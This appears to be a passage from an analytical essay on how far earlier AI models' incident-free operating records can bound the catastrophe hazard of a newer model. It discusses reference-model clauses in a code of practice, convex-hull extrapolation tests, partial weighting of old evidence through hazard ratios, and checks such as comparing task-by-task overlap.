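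A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference model without having gone through the Code's full risk assessment, if the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. For a later model to serve as the reference, the developer must have completed the assessment and submitted a report. This requirement should prevent a chain in which each model is slightly more capable than the last and serves as the reference for the next, because a model exempted from parts of the assessment hasn't completed it.

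If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to meet the full requirements for the newer model. At the worked example's limit of 0.063 a month, the risk over those six months could reach 32 percent.

A separate clause exempts a model from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The clause doesn't mention a safety margin. A developer that underestimated its model's capability could therefore leave it poorly protected against theft.

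The rule suits a smaller version of an assessed model that was trained similarly and scores lower on tests that are not yet saturated. It is much less reliable for a model that gets the same scores but was built with a new training method.

### When a familiar system looks new

A proxy can also place a system outside the observed range when the system's hazard-relevant capability is within that range. Changing the test setup, but not the model, nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Leaked answers can also raise a score. An analyst misled by such a score discards valid evidence, and replacing it takes another 1,000 system-months if the hazard to be demonstrated is 0.003 a month.

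Compute thresholds produce this error as training becomes cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in a statement that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations may soon cover many models that are not among the most advanced. They cited estimates of hundreds of such models within a few years, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. A model that only matches the best models of two years earlier could then face rules meant for new dangers.

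Adding measures makes the hull test more likely to raise a false alarm. With k measures, the hull has no volume unless there are at least k + 1 earlier systems. If eight systems are described by nine measures, almost any new system therefore falls outside their hull. King and Zeng warn that including irrelevant variables can wrongly make a question look like extrapolation. After other researchers proposed different measures of extrapolation, King and Zeng (2009) conceded in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that their own may be too conservative if the analyst's assumptions about the model are correct, but added that researchers usually aren't certain of those assumptions.

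An analyst can give an old record partial weight. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the practice of using either all of a record or none of it. Their example is a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now drive in summer. They assume 80 percent confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They then calculate the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety consistent with these assumptions and the driving record.

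After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the car's summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with at least 84.4 percent confidence. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises that minimum confidence to about 89.9 percent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios are equivalent to about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds little confidence because the assumptions limit how much it can count.

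The car in this example stays the same, and the authors leave changes to the system itself for future work. The assumption that the new situation is no worse would also be hard to defend for a more capable AI model. But a hazard model can give partial credit by dividing each old system's exposure by the estimated ratio of the new system's hazard to the old one's:

upper limit = 3 / (T1/m1 + T2/m2 + …)

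Here T is an earlier system's exposure in months and m is the ratio. Suppose the 1,000 months in the worked example have a ratio of 21, and another system that closely matches the new one has run for 200 months, also without a catastrophe. Counting all the months in full gives a limit of 3/1,200, or 0.0025 a month, which is far too low. Discarding the older systems gives 3/200, or 0.015. Partial credit gives 3/(47 + 200), or 0.012, which is only modestly lower because the old systems are so much weaker. With a ratio of 2, the limit would be about 0.004.

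### Checks before reusing a record

An analyst should compare measures that have different weaknesses. Pretraining loss, a general index and a test of the specific danger make a better set than two indices built from the same benchmarks, which would be affected by the same leaked answers and reach their ceilings together. The analyst should also record access, safeguards and the results of tests of how the system tends to behave.

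If the measures disagree, the analyst should treat the system as possibly outside the observed range, even before finding out which measure is wrong. Suppose a system's loss is no better than its predecessors', but it scores 18 points higher than they did on a general index and 25 points higher on a hacking test. For a catastrophe that depends on hacking, the analyst should base the provisional limit on the 25-point difference. If hazard doubles every 10 points, a limit of 0.003 a month becomes 0.017.

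Matching scores from the old and new systems are informative only if the tests could have shown a difference. A useful precaution is to count a match only where both systems score between 10 and 90 percent, the range Epoch AI requires for the scores that qualify a model for an ECI. If the old system is still available, evaluators should also rerun it alongside the new one with the same tools and computing budget.

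Comparing answers task by task can reveal differences that a total score hides. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one way to judge whether a modified model has become a new one. Suppose two models each pass 80 of 100 tasks. They should pass mostly the same tasks if their abilities are similar, but would share only about 64 passes if their successes were unrelated. An overlap close to 64 would be a strong sign that the equal scores come from different abilities.

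An analyst should give full credit only to exposure from systems that match the new one on every measure. Suppose the 1,000 system-months without a catastrophe come from several models. Models that match the new one's general score account for 900 of those months. Of these, 500 come from models that also match its hacking score, and 200 from models that also had the same internet access and safeguards. Counting only those 200 months raises the upper limit on the hazard from 0.003 a month to 0.015. The other 800 months can still count in part, but the analyst has to state the hazard ratios used to discount them. If no earlier system matches, any limit estimated from the record depends entirely on those ratios.
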